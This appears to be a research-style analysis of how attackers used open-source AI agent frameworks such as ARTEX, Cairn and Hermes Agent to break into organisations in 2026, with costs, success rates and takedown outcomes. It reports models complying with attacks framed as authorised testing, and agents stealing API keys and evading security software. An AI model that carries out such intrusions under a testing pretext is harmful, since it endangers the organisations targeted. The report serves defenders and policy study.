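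Nine out of 200 is less than 5 percent, but the nine were important. Bot Mutiny lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike thinks the group probably got into a third foreign ministry. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes almost none of the operator's time. Nine is a minimum, because it includes only the break-ins CrowdStrike could confirm.

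The agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the pace of a human, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). That implies a human pace of about 40 commands an hour. The agents didn't necessarily achieve 37 times as much, because an agent may try a dozen variations of an attack that an expert would immediately know could not work.

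The ConnectWise numbers are even less certain. The FBI wrote on 13 November that the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer accounts). Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert from six days later, reports "attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants. One version presumably corrects the other, and the difference is large because all of those sign-ins could have failed. Until the FBI clarifies, it is safer to count the 2,250 tenants as targets.

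| Case | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance | Several institutions | Personal information on about 67,000 people stolen |
| Japanese finance | Several institutions | No figure in Greig's report |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | Confirmed break-ins at nine |
| ConnectWise | More than 2,250 downstream tenants | Access or only attempted sign-ins, depending on the version of the alert |

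### The official alerts

The FBI published its first alert on 13 November, for organisations in ten sectors from finance to law. In the alert, the FBI says some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours. Greig reports that Canadian officials had dealt with equally fast incidents in cloud systems, though these may be among those the FBI described.

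The three-hour figure is from the fastest cases, and the FBI gives neither an average nor a comparable time for human attackers. But if an attack this fast starts at midnight and the security team arrives at nine, the intruder may have had administrator access for six hours.

The alert came out in the same week that airports stopped flights across the United States, Microsoft Outlook went down, and JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had technical problems. An FBI official said that none of these problems appeared to be connected to ARTEX, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

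CISA followed on 30 November with its alert on agentic offensive frameworks in general, which listed ARTEX first among five examples. Greig mentions the alert alongside recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others. The alert doesn't link those breaches to any framework, so it gives no reason to add them to ARTEX's total.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, widened the bureau's earlier warning by treating ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. As ThreatRoundup notes, the FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were.

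In the December announcement, the FBI tells organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards. It also recommends automated testing of their own networks, because an occasional penetration test shows only how well they would resist an attacker working at human speed. The developer published ARTEX for this kind of automated testing. The FBI therefore accepts much of the defensive case for such tools, although a company could follow its advice with a commercial product from a vendor that vets its customers.

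Nobody has measured how many additional attacks ARTEX caused. Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, wrote on 23 November of "explosive growth" in successful agentic attacks over three weeks. Both reports are consistent with agents having a large effect, but the firms' figure covers all breaches, and neither source separates the effect of ARTEX from that of Cairn and its other rivals.

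### Which models the attackers used, and where they ran

An analysis reported by the FBI found that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common in attacker-controlled ARTEX installations. The FBI attributes this to their capability, relatively low price and lack of visible guardrails when a task looked like penetration testing. Vapor Panda also relied mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes as unidentified.

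Price matters because these agents read a lot of text. Trent writes that in one intrusion Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. At the prices in AISI's cost comparison, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $1,190 with Claude Opus. These estimates are rough because the prices are for a different DeepSeek model and a different mix of tokens. A spy agency could easily pay either amount to get into a foreign ministry, but the difference adds up over 200 targets.

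DeepSeek has released the weights of several of its models, so an attacker could run one privately. Most ARTEX attackers probably used hosted models instead. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to external providers, and CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda's other model commercial. The FBI doesn't say who owned the servers that ran the DeepSeek models. It could have been DeepSeek, another host or, in some cases, the attackers.

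Amazon's findings point more clearly to hosted models. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, says the company's network of decoy servers, MadPot, received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests contained the agents' operating memory, so Amazon could read about the campaigns they were working on, a disclosure that *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes as inadvertent.

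Several China-linked groups used ARTEX to steal access to AI models on a large scale. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the agents looked for AI applications that companies had left open to the internet. These applications hold API keys, which work like passwords and let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran their agents, which then searched for more keys. Amazon, quoted by Greig, calls this "self-sustaining". In a separate campaign, attackers used deepfakes to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

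Application Security Standards cautions that this evidence comes from decoys, not victims. It is good evidence of what the attackers were trying to do, but it doesn't show how many companies lost keys or how much they paid for other people's attacks.

Attackers who use hosted models through stolen keys can be monitored and banned, so they presumably get something from those models that a local one wouldn't provide. One likely advantage is computing power. Vapor Panda's agents used 1.4 billion tokens over 11 days, an average of nearly 1,500 a second, for one intrusion among many. A gaming computer would struggle to keep up with several such intrusions at once.

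ARTEX is therefore strong evidence that attackers will use an open-source framework, but weak evidence for a concern about offline models in particular. The findings from the FBI, CrowdStrike and Amazon described above include no confirmed intrusion with a model on the attacker's own hardware. A similar absence meant little for AIRecon and METATRON, because nobody could see what their users were doing. It means more here, because investigators have examined attackers' own installations, where the settings can reveal which model an agent used. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports 1,465 hosts with exposed copies of the framework in early November, so if local models were common among ARTEX attackers, investigators should have found some. However, the sample favours careless attackers, and someone who takes the trouble to run a model privately may also secure the server.

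The case also suggests that attackers may gain less from going offline than expected. They would escape the API controls, but those controls don't seem to have hindered them much with the models they liked best. A local model adds little risk if the alternative is a cheap hosted model that rarely refuses.

If DeepSeek and other hosts became stricter, attackers could move to weights they had already downloaded, using rented servers if their own machines were too slow. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Sabin that open-weight models were getting close to frontier capabilities and that, combined with ARTEX and Cairn, they were "really hitting organizations hard". For now, open weights seem to matter to ARTEX attackers mainly as a source of cheap hosted models, and as a fallback.

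### Skill, or speed and scale?

The FBI wrote in November that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets at once. CISA wrote seventeen days later that such frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The agencies seem to disagree about how worried people should be about novice attackers.

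CISA's statement is about what attackers do and the FBI's is about who can do it, so the two are compatible. If a beginner uses ARTEX to carry out a well-known attack that used to take an expert, both agencies are right. A few days after its first alert, the FBI also described the threat in terms close to CISA's, writing on X that criminals and states were using AI to run "familiar techniques at machine speed", according to ABC News.

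The claim about skill, however, goes further than CISA's and has less evidence. Most of the ARTEX users investigators identified were experienced. Vapor Panda had been spying for five years before it adopted the framework, and Cornelißen reports that it probably wanted more access in less time and did not have a new mission. Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attackers were also linked to the Chinese state. The people who attacked the South Korean institutions may have been beginners, but nobody has publicly shown this.

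The best evidence about unskilled attackers comes from an earlier campaign that used other AI tools. Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any vulnerabilities in the firewalls. When the attacker met good defences, they moved on to an easier target. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the attacker had trouble writing new exploit code or working out why an attempt had failed.

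AI thus helped a weak hacker do damage in dozens of countries, which supports the FBI's concern. CISA could cite the same case, because AI didn't enable that hacker to carry out a difficult intrusion. Moses concluded that the advantage was efficiency and scale.

ARTEX may well have changed this. The FortiGate attacker failed at adapting, which is what ARTEX's agents are built to do. According to Trent, the agents switched to another route when they were blocked in the Vapor Panda campaign. The FBI's claim is therefore plausible, but the published cases don't yet establish it. A confirmed complex intrusion by someone known to be inexperienced would be good evidence for the claim, and a trial in which beginners attacked the same test network with and without ARTEX would be better evidence.

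According to ThreatRoundup, humans also still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and Trent describes Vapor Panda's campaign as a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents. This is compatible with the FBI's statement that ARTEX needs little human involvement once it has an objective, but choosing a good objective can take expertise. A spy has to know which ministry is worth entering and which documents matter. A thief looking for API keys or customer records needs to know much less, because both are easy to recognise and to sell or use. If ARTEX has lowered the skill barrier, it has probably lowered it most for this kind of theft.

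The agents' noisiness also matters more to some attackers than to others. The FBI writes that ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that may trigger alarms, but that defenders have little time to respond. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that the noise may not bother criminals who only need to steal something valuable before anyone stops them. It should be a bigger drawback for a spy who hopes to stay in a network for months. Trent reports that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided machines running certain security software, which suggests some effort to avoid detection.

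The FBI records several attempts by ARTEX attackers to spread from one machine to the servers that control a whole network. Endpoint protection blocked all of them. This supports CISA's view that familiar defences still work against these frameworks, if a company has installed them on the machines the agent reaches.

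## Cairn and PentAGI: what attackers' own records show

CrowdStrike could count Vapor Panda's targets because the group had left its ARTEX server open to the internet. Users of Cairn, another free agent framework, made the same mistake so often that in October 2026 one researcher was reading the records of about two dozen malicious installations. These records are the best available evidence of how often such attacks succeed and what they cost, and the FBI and CISA alerts contain very little on either.

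### How Cairn works

As Zorz explains in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Cairn runs the usual agent loop and logs each result as a new fact, which the model reads before picking the next action. 林 writes in *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (2026) that several agents can share one record and that the operator can add hints while they work.

Cairn's project page presents it as a general problem-solving engine, with security testing as one of its uses. Its author, known online as le1xia0, wrote on X that it "was not designed for hacking attacks".

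Users run Cairn from a web control panel that has no login by default, as the developer slabb notes in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (2026). If a user puts the panel on the internet without adding protection, anyone who finds the address can read it. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched for such panels and identified more than 20 as probably malicious in *Inside Cairn* (2026). Many others seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were unknowingly publishing their clients' weaknesses. Arghire counts at least three separate attackers in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026).

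### Fifty dollars per break-in

The most prolific attacker was a Chinese speaker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Fagerland did not name the victims, but Reuters identified them by reviewing the attacker's records.

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, reports that the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites between 25 September and mid-October, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful hack. The attacker seemed to be using both DeepSeek and Claude Code.

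A hundred of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, about 8 percent. The campaign cost $5,000, or about $4 per site attempted and $50 per break-in. The $50 includes the cost of the roughly eleven failed attempts for each success.

Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours, compared with the three hours the FBI reported for the fastest ARTEX intrusions. The attacker made up for this by running many attacks at once. A hundred 23-hour break-ins total 2,300 hours, but three weeks has only 504, so on average four or five successful attacks must have been running at any moment. If failed attacks took as long as successful ones, the average for all attacks was about 55.

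Like Vapor Panda, this attacker had little reason to use a local model, which would have saved only about $4 per site.

At the prices in AISI's comparison, $4 buys about 340 million tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro but fewer than 5 million from Claude Opus. The attacker probably used DeepSeek for most of the work, or else the estimate leaves out part of the Claude cost.

### What the $50 leaves out

Fagerland's estimate covers only tokens. The attacker also needed servers, and someone had to choose the targets, write the instructions and review the results. If that work took 100 hours at $30 an hour, it would add $3,000 in total and raise the cost per break-in from $50 to $80. An attacker who used stolen API keys, as some ARTEX users did, would spend less than $50.

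It is harder to judge how much the operator's skill mattered. The instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, about the length of a short English paragraph, but they set out the attacker's preferred tactics. Whoever wrote them knew something about breaking into websites. We can't tell from this campaign whether a beginner would have done as well with a vaguer request.

It is also uncertain whether all of the hundred break-ins happened, because the count comes largely from the agents' own records. 林 reports that NorForge checked one task marked as complete and found the agent's backdoor still on the website of a large hardware supplier. Some other tasks stopped once the agent had confirmed a weakness. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and Cummins was investigating one at a supplier.

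ARTEMIS offers a rough idea of how far to trust an agent's own reports. Of the 11 findings each version submitted, two were invalid in one case and five in the other. If Cairn's agents were equally unreliable, the attacker really broke into between 55 and 82 sites, at a cost of $61 to $92 each. That is still very cheap. (A working backdoor is also easier for an agent to verify than many of the flaws ARTEMIS reported, so the true error rate may be lower.)

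Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information and was separate from its other systems. Breaking into a large company's support site is much less serious than breaking into its internal network. Other Cairn users went after money more directly. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

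Judging marginal risk also requires knowing what the same campaign would have cost without an agent, and nobody has published that. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional tester, 23 hours of work would cost $1,380, but a professional would probably give up on most online shops long before then. The better comparison may be with attacks that nobody would have attempted, because an expert's time was worth more than anything they could have stolen from the shop.

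### A smaller campaign against chosen targets

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers a more selective group of Cairn users. The group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Zorz reports that it gained access to or took data from ten of those organisations. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that one operator or a small team was collecting intelligence for China.

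These attackers succeeded in more than half of cases (10 of 19), compared with 8 percent for the attacker who went after online shops, probably in part because they were better prepared. They used a customised fork of Cairn with a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. For one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, they gave the agents network addresses and shared passwords that someone had collected beforehand. They also went back to targets where their first attempt had failed.

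The share may be somewhat lower. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, so there may have been more than 19 targets. "Access or data" is also a broad category. At one organisation it meant about 500 user records exposed through a badly protected registration page. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records.

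The attackers apparently tried to keep costs down. They used GLM 5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and the stronger V4 Pro for four. They mostly switched to Pro when Flash had failed against a target. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused the work, which the attackers presented as authorised testing. Zorz doesn't say whose servers ran the models.

Seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. The last group seems especially exposed to cheap attacks. Small charities often have little money for security, and many have probably been safe mainly because skilled intruders didn't have time for them. Attackers need little reason to target them if an attempt costs a few dollars.

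### Were the attacks sophisticated?

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets but had not made the exploitation more complex. Most of the exploited flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old public vulnerabilities. CISA reached much the same conclusion about agentic frameworks in general.

Fagerland was more impressed. In one case he watched, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected with it. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through a subtle flaw in one of those systems. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, referring to unskilled hackers who run other people's programs. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, by Zeljka Zorz (2026), describes a stronger example. After a day of failed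 attempts, Cairn's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application, so fixing old vulnerabilities would not have stopped the attack.

Most of the successes probably came from familiar flaws, and many of the rest from repeated attempts. An agent will keep trying variations of an attack on one website for a day, which few people would do to break into an online shop. But a framework that can find even a few unknown flaws this way adds more to the older tools than a faster scanner would.

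### Hermes Agent: an attack without a hacking framework

Unit 42 had earlier investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who didn't use a hacking framework. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose agent framework, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* dates Unit 42's report to 30 July 2026.

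Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May. The agent first tried a known vulnerability in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of the program online and one vulnerable target, but that target's settings blocked the attack. The agent decided the program wasn't worth more effort, compared ten other product families and chose one with about 25,000 copies in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the software version on roughly 40 and found three out of date. The exploit needed a form that didn't require a login, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 other systems also failed. Unit 42 found no instructions from the operator after the first one.

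UT Austin's title is thus accurate about the agent's independence, but the agent did not break into any targets in the campaign it ran on its own. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organisations and took control of 11 systems that ran a programming tool. These were the only confirmed successes. The attacker tried more than 460 targets across both methods, so about 3 percent of the attempts are known to have succeeded. The attacker had also deleted a list of further targets, and Unit 42 could not tell how many were on it.

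Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but by its own account the agent checked about 40 addresses and compared ten product families. A competent person with a few scripts could probably have done that in a day. Unit 42 also thinks the agent came close to success, because less strictly configured targets would have been vulnerable. That is true, but requiring a login is one of the most common defences, so an agent that can't get past one will often fail.

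The case still matters for decisions about release. If every developer of a hacking framework withheld the code, attackers could still use general-purpose frameworks such as Hermes Agent or commercial coding tools. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes 28 chat sessions between criminals and the agent in Cursor, a program for writing software. The security company Gambit found the chats on an exposed server linked to a ransomware group. Few people would argue for withholding coding tools because criminals can use them.

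Withholding a specialised framework could still hinder attackers, because such frameworks can add capability. ARTEMIS outscored Codex on Stanford's network when both used the same model. But a determined user can often supply the missing capability themselves. The Hermes operator wrote add-ons for finding and exploiting targets, and the Cairn users in Unit 42's later case had their own package of skills. Withholding code therefore mainly slows people who can't write such additions.

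Hermes Agent accessed DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could in principle have monitored the requests or closed the account. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the attacker. Unit 42 infers that the attacker preferred DeepSeek because it was more permissive. As with ARTEX, the attacker apparently didn't need a local model because a lenient hosted one was good enough.

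### PentAGI

PentAGI, from the developer VXControl, is openly a penetration-testing system. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, a lead agent directs a researcher that looks up vulnerabilities, a developer that plans the attack, and an executor that runs commands inside containers. Like AIRecon, PentAGI uses Kali Linux for its security tools and stores what it has learned.

Users can connect PentAGI to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and several other providers, or run a local model through Ollama. The minimum requirements, two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, are enough for the framework but not for a capable model. An optional feature that maps the relationships between targets and vulnerabilities needs an OpenAI key whichever model runs the agents. The feature is off by default, and a user who wants to keep a client's data off outside servers has to leave it off.

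VXControl recommends that professional users put the containers on a separate server from the main controls. Optional monitoring software can trace what the agents decided and how the model performed. These features help a tester supervise the agents and explain their work to a client.

The attackers' records described here contain no cost or success rate for PentAGI. Cairn has a clearer history of misuse. Sabin reports that Google found attackers using Cairn during an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. Google Threat Intelligence Group published that finding in a report on 16 November, where it also wrote that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems.

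The lack of PentAGI records is weak evidence that criminals avoid it. Cairn's control panel is open to anyone by default, whereas other programs need an access token to use PentAGI's API. Researchers would therefore probably find more records from Cairn even if criminals used the two equally often.

### Whose records researchers find

The same problem affects all the success rates so far, since researchers mostly see the attackers who fail to protect their servers.

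| Campaign | Targets tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn against online shops | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 | About 8% |
| Cairn against chosen organisations | At least 19 | 10 | About half |
| Hermes Agent and manual attacks | More than 460 systems | 14 confirmed, all manual | About 3% |
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed | Under 5% |

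An average of these four shares would mean very little, because they don't measure quite the same thing. A target may be a single website or a whole organisation, and a success may be an agent's own log entry or a break-in that investigators confirmed.

Records from careless operators could make agents look worse or better than they are. Operators who forget to protect a server may also be bad at choosing targets, in which case careful attackers succeed more often than they do. But careless operators may also prefer large, noisy campaigns, which would make the typical attack look bigger and cheaper than it is. Reuters reported on the most prolific of the attackers Fagerland found, so its figure of more than 100 victims is closer to a maximum for the group than to an average. A success rate across all two dozen panels would be more useful.

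Some records were exposed for reasons other than carelessness, though. Cairn's lack of a login exposed legitimate professionals as well as criminals, so those records probably include some fairly competent people. In the Hermes case, Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* blames a careless mistake by the attacker, but Unit 42 found that the agent made the mistake. When asked over Telegram to start a file server, the agent shared the operator's entire home directory, including passwords for AI services and its own session logs. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, for instance emptying folders of exploits after use. As attackers give agents more of their work, such mistakes may expose some who would not have made them themselves.

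Investigations that start with a victim can correct part of the bias, because they don't depend on the attacker leaving a server open. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, co-wrote Google Threat Intelligence Group's October guidance on agentic frameworks. Investigators like Mandiant's can also see careful attackers, but only if somebody noticed the attack, and they rarely learn how many other targets the attacker tried or what the tokens cost.

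Attackers' records are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they do it. One campaign is enough to show that somebody can break into websites for less than $100 each in AI fees, even if many of the agents' claims were false. The records may become harder to find as attackers read about these cases and protect their panels. The customised Cairn server in Unit 42's case already had a login page.

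## CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX: what happens when the code is withdrawn

In autumn 2026 the owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, two agent frameworks that attackers were using, deleted them from GitHub. A developer can do this without help from a model provider and without changing the program, but deletion doesn't affect copies other people already have. After ARTEX was deleted, the number of its installations visible on the internet grew much faster than before.

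### ThreatBook buys CyberStrikeAI and closes it

CyberStrikeAI's makers described it as a platform that "connects planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace". They told users on its GitHub page to test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired the project in late September 2026. On 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub. The company said it did this because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI.

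Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had described one such campaign earlier that month. The attackers targeted educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries, and *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) links them to China. Once inside a network, they used CyberStrikeAI and went from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, write that the implant, the program left on a captured machine, "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". Presumably they mean that the agents decide what it does next.

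The headline of ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) says the data theft took less than 60 minutes. That figure probably excludes the initial break-in, so it isn't comparable with the three hours the FBI gave for the fastest ARTEX intrusions.

CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to a copy of the project page archived on 10 October and cited by The Hacker News. It probably had more forks by the time ThreatBook acted. When an owner deletes a public repository, GitHub keeps the forks and makes one of them the new parent. Independent forks of CyberStrikeAI were still online four days after the announcement.

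ThreatBook told users to question the safety of these forks. It also sells a replacement, a closed edition with more features, only to verified enterprises. Restricting sales this way is close to the structured access that Happe and colleagues recommend. ThreatBook may sincerely want to keep the tool from criminals, but it also gains customers if people stop trusting the free copies. The seller of Cobalt Strike screened its customers too, and criminals still got cracked copies.

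ThreatBook owned the project for about two months before closing it. If it had closed the project on the day of the purchase, attackers would not have received the October and November updates, but the archived page suggests that many hundreds of copies already existed by then.

Nobody has yet published a count of CyberStrikeAI installations from after the withdrawal. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, was finding around 500 in its daily scans in the week before the announcement. Its later scans should show whether that number falls, although a fall could also mean that attackers are hiding their installations better.

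### ARTEX after 8 October

ARTEX's developer deleted the code and wrote in a statement on GitHub that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The statement added that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, reports speaking to several people who were still distributing the code for anyone to download.

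An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the day the original was removed. By 24 November the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The original had received at most about 2,000 stars in ten weeks. The Hacker News counts a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, among the renamed forks.

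The same article gives the best-known count of ARTEX's web consoles, the pages from which operators control the agents. Researchers found 8,427 of them on the public internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The article doesn't name the researchers, but it links to a report by Intezer, the company whose researcher Litvak had traced attackers' use of open-source tools in 2020.

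The researchers searched records from Validin, a service that regularly visits internet addresses and saves what it finds. Every build of ARTEX has the same favicon, the small icon a browser displays in a tab, and most people who rename a fork don't change it. A search for the icon therefore finds the original, the translation and many of the forks.

| Period | ARTEX consoles appearing for the first time |
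|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 a week |
| All of 1 June to the removal | About 830 in total |
| After the removal | 900 to 1,300 a week |

The numbers don't establish The Hacker News's claim that pulling the code backfired. ARTEX was already spreading quickly, since almost all of the first 830 consoles must have appeared in September and early October. CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean attacks the day before the removal, and weeks of press coverage followed. Many people must have first heard of ARTEX that month, including defenders who installed it to see how it worked. It might have spread just as fast, or faster, if the original had stayed online.

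The removal may have drawn some extra attention to the copies, but there is no way to separate this from the effect of the attacks. It is safer to conclude only that deleting the code did not stop ARTEX from spreading.

The translation seems to have contributed less than its popularity suggests. Among the consoles whose language the researchers could read, 80 percent were in Chinese, 19 percent in English and about 1 percent in Korean. If the rest had the same mix, about 1,600 of the 8,427 were in English, far fewer than the translation's 6,900 forks. On 20 November the translation gained a fork about every two minutes, or some 700 in a day. Making a fork takes one click, and many of these people probably never ran the program. (The language is that of the software, so a Chinese console may belong to someone who doesn't speak Chinese.)

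### Why the counts disagree

Several organisations have counted exposed frameworks, with results from under 1,500 to over 8,000. They counted different things at different times.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Published 5 November | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 |
| FBI, citing Censys | 13 November | Exposed ARTEX consoles | Over 1,600 |
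| The Shadowserver Foundation | 23 November, one day | Exposed copies of 15 frameworks | About 4,200 |
| Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Every address that had an ARTEX console at any time | 8,427 |

Censys, like Shadowserver, scans the internet. Greig reports that the FBI credited Censys with the figure of over 1,600, while Lake gives 1,465 on Censys's own site. The FBI may have used a later search, since about a thousand new consoles were appearing each week.

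Intezer's total is the largest mainly because it adds up consoles seen over almost six months. The researchers counted addresses, so an operator who moves a console to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable at the same address for eight days, while 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more.

Shadowserver's count of 4,200 covers exposed copies of all 15 frameworks on a single day. ARTEX made up around 70 percent of the exposed copies on most days, or roughly 2,900. Intezer found about 4,200 consoles of ARTEX alone in the final week of its data. A weekly count will be higher than a daily one because so many consoles are short-lived, and Intezer's method also includes some forks that Shadowserver lists separately.

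The number of ARTEX consoles probably rose substantially in November. A scan on 23 November found roughly 2,900, about twice what Censys had reported less than three weeks earlier, although the two scanners may not be equally good at finding them. Switzerland's cyber agency, quoted by The Hacker News, also found that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled" since October.

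### Consoles and attackers

A researcher who finds a console knows that somebody installed the framework and left it visible. The installer may be a penetration tester, a student, or a security company studying the tool. The researchers behind the 8,427 figure say that many of the consoles belong to researchers and red teams (testers who simulate an attack on their own organisation or a client).

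Shadowserver has somewhat better evidence of hostile use. It runs honeypots, decoy systems that have no legitimate visitors, and between 9 and 23 November they received traffic from more than 80 addresses running one of the frameworks. That number is equal to about 2 percent of the 4,200 copies online at the end of that period. The real share of attackers is probably higher, because an attacker can send traffic from a different address than the console's, and most targets aren't honeypots. But a careless researcher scanning the whole internet would also reach the honeypots.

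*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 155 of the 1,465 hosts, or 10.6 percent, also ran at least one other program that Censys classes as a threat. These programs included Cobalt Strike, which legitimate security testers also use, and ScopeSentry, a vulnerability scanner maintained by ARTEX's developer. Another 43 hosts ran software for relaying or reselling access to language models. This software usually forwards requests to other servers, so it isn't evidence that the operators ran models locally. The 32 hosts with publicly readable folders of attack tools, including programs for use after a break-in, are more suspicious.

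The number of operators is also unclear. About 650 of the hosts sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, and a single person or hosting business might control each block. Excluding both blocks leaves about 815 installations that look distinct.

The daily figures change too abruptly to be a count of attackers. Shadowserver's count for PentestCode, another framework, tripled to over 600 in a day, while PentAGI's fell from over 400 to below 200 within a week. Hundreds of criminals are unlikely to have adopted PentestCode overnight. A change in how the scanner recognises it, or one user starting many copies, would more easily explain the jump.

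All of these counts also miss installations behind a firewall or on a private network, as the FBI pointed out about ARTEX, so they probably miss the most careful attackers. The counts help track how widely the software spreads, but the number of confirmed break-ins would be a better measure of harm, and nobody has that number for ARTEX as a whole.

### What removal can still achieve

Deleting the original stops its author's updates, and bugs take longer to fix without the person who usually understands the code best. But others have already taken over ARTEX. The Hacker News reports that ReversingLabs, a security company, analysed 184 builds from 11 forks. An old framework can also improve without code changes when users connect a better model, as happened with Cochise. Losing the author's updates will therefore probably hinder attackers less than it would with an ordinary hacking tool, whose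 new abilities have to come from its programmers.

Removal also makes the remaining copies harder to trust. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that a Docker image of ARTEX contained a backdoor, which gives whoever added it hidden access. A Docker image is a package that lets people run a program without installing each part themselves. An ARTEX server is worth breaking into because it may hold paid API keys and a list of weaknesses in other people's networks.

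Some criminals may avoid unofficial copies for this reason. Honest testers have more to lose, though, because a backdoor could expose a client's weaknesses to a stranger, while a criminal can run the software on a rented server and abandon it. Both can read the source code first, or have a model read it, but people who choose a ready-made image usually do so to avoid that work.

Removing the code early should work much better than removing it late. In August, when fewer than ten new ARTEX consoles appeared each week, few people had a copy and hardly anyone had heard of the project. A developer who watches for misuse might have a few weeks in which deletion still helps, but the evidence that would persuade them to act tends to come too late. Misuse of ARTEX began no later than August, and the first detailed public report came out in October.

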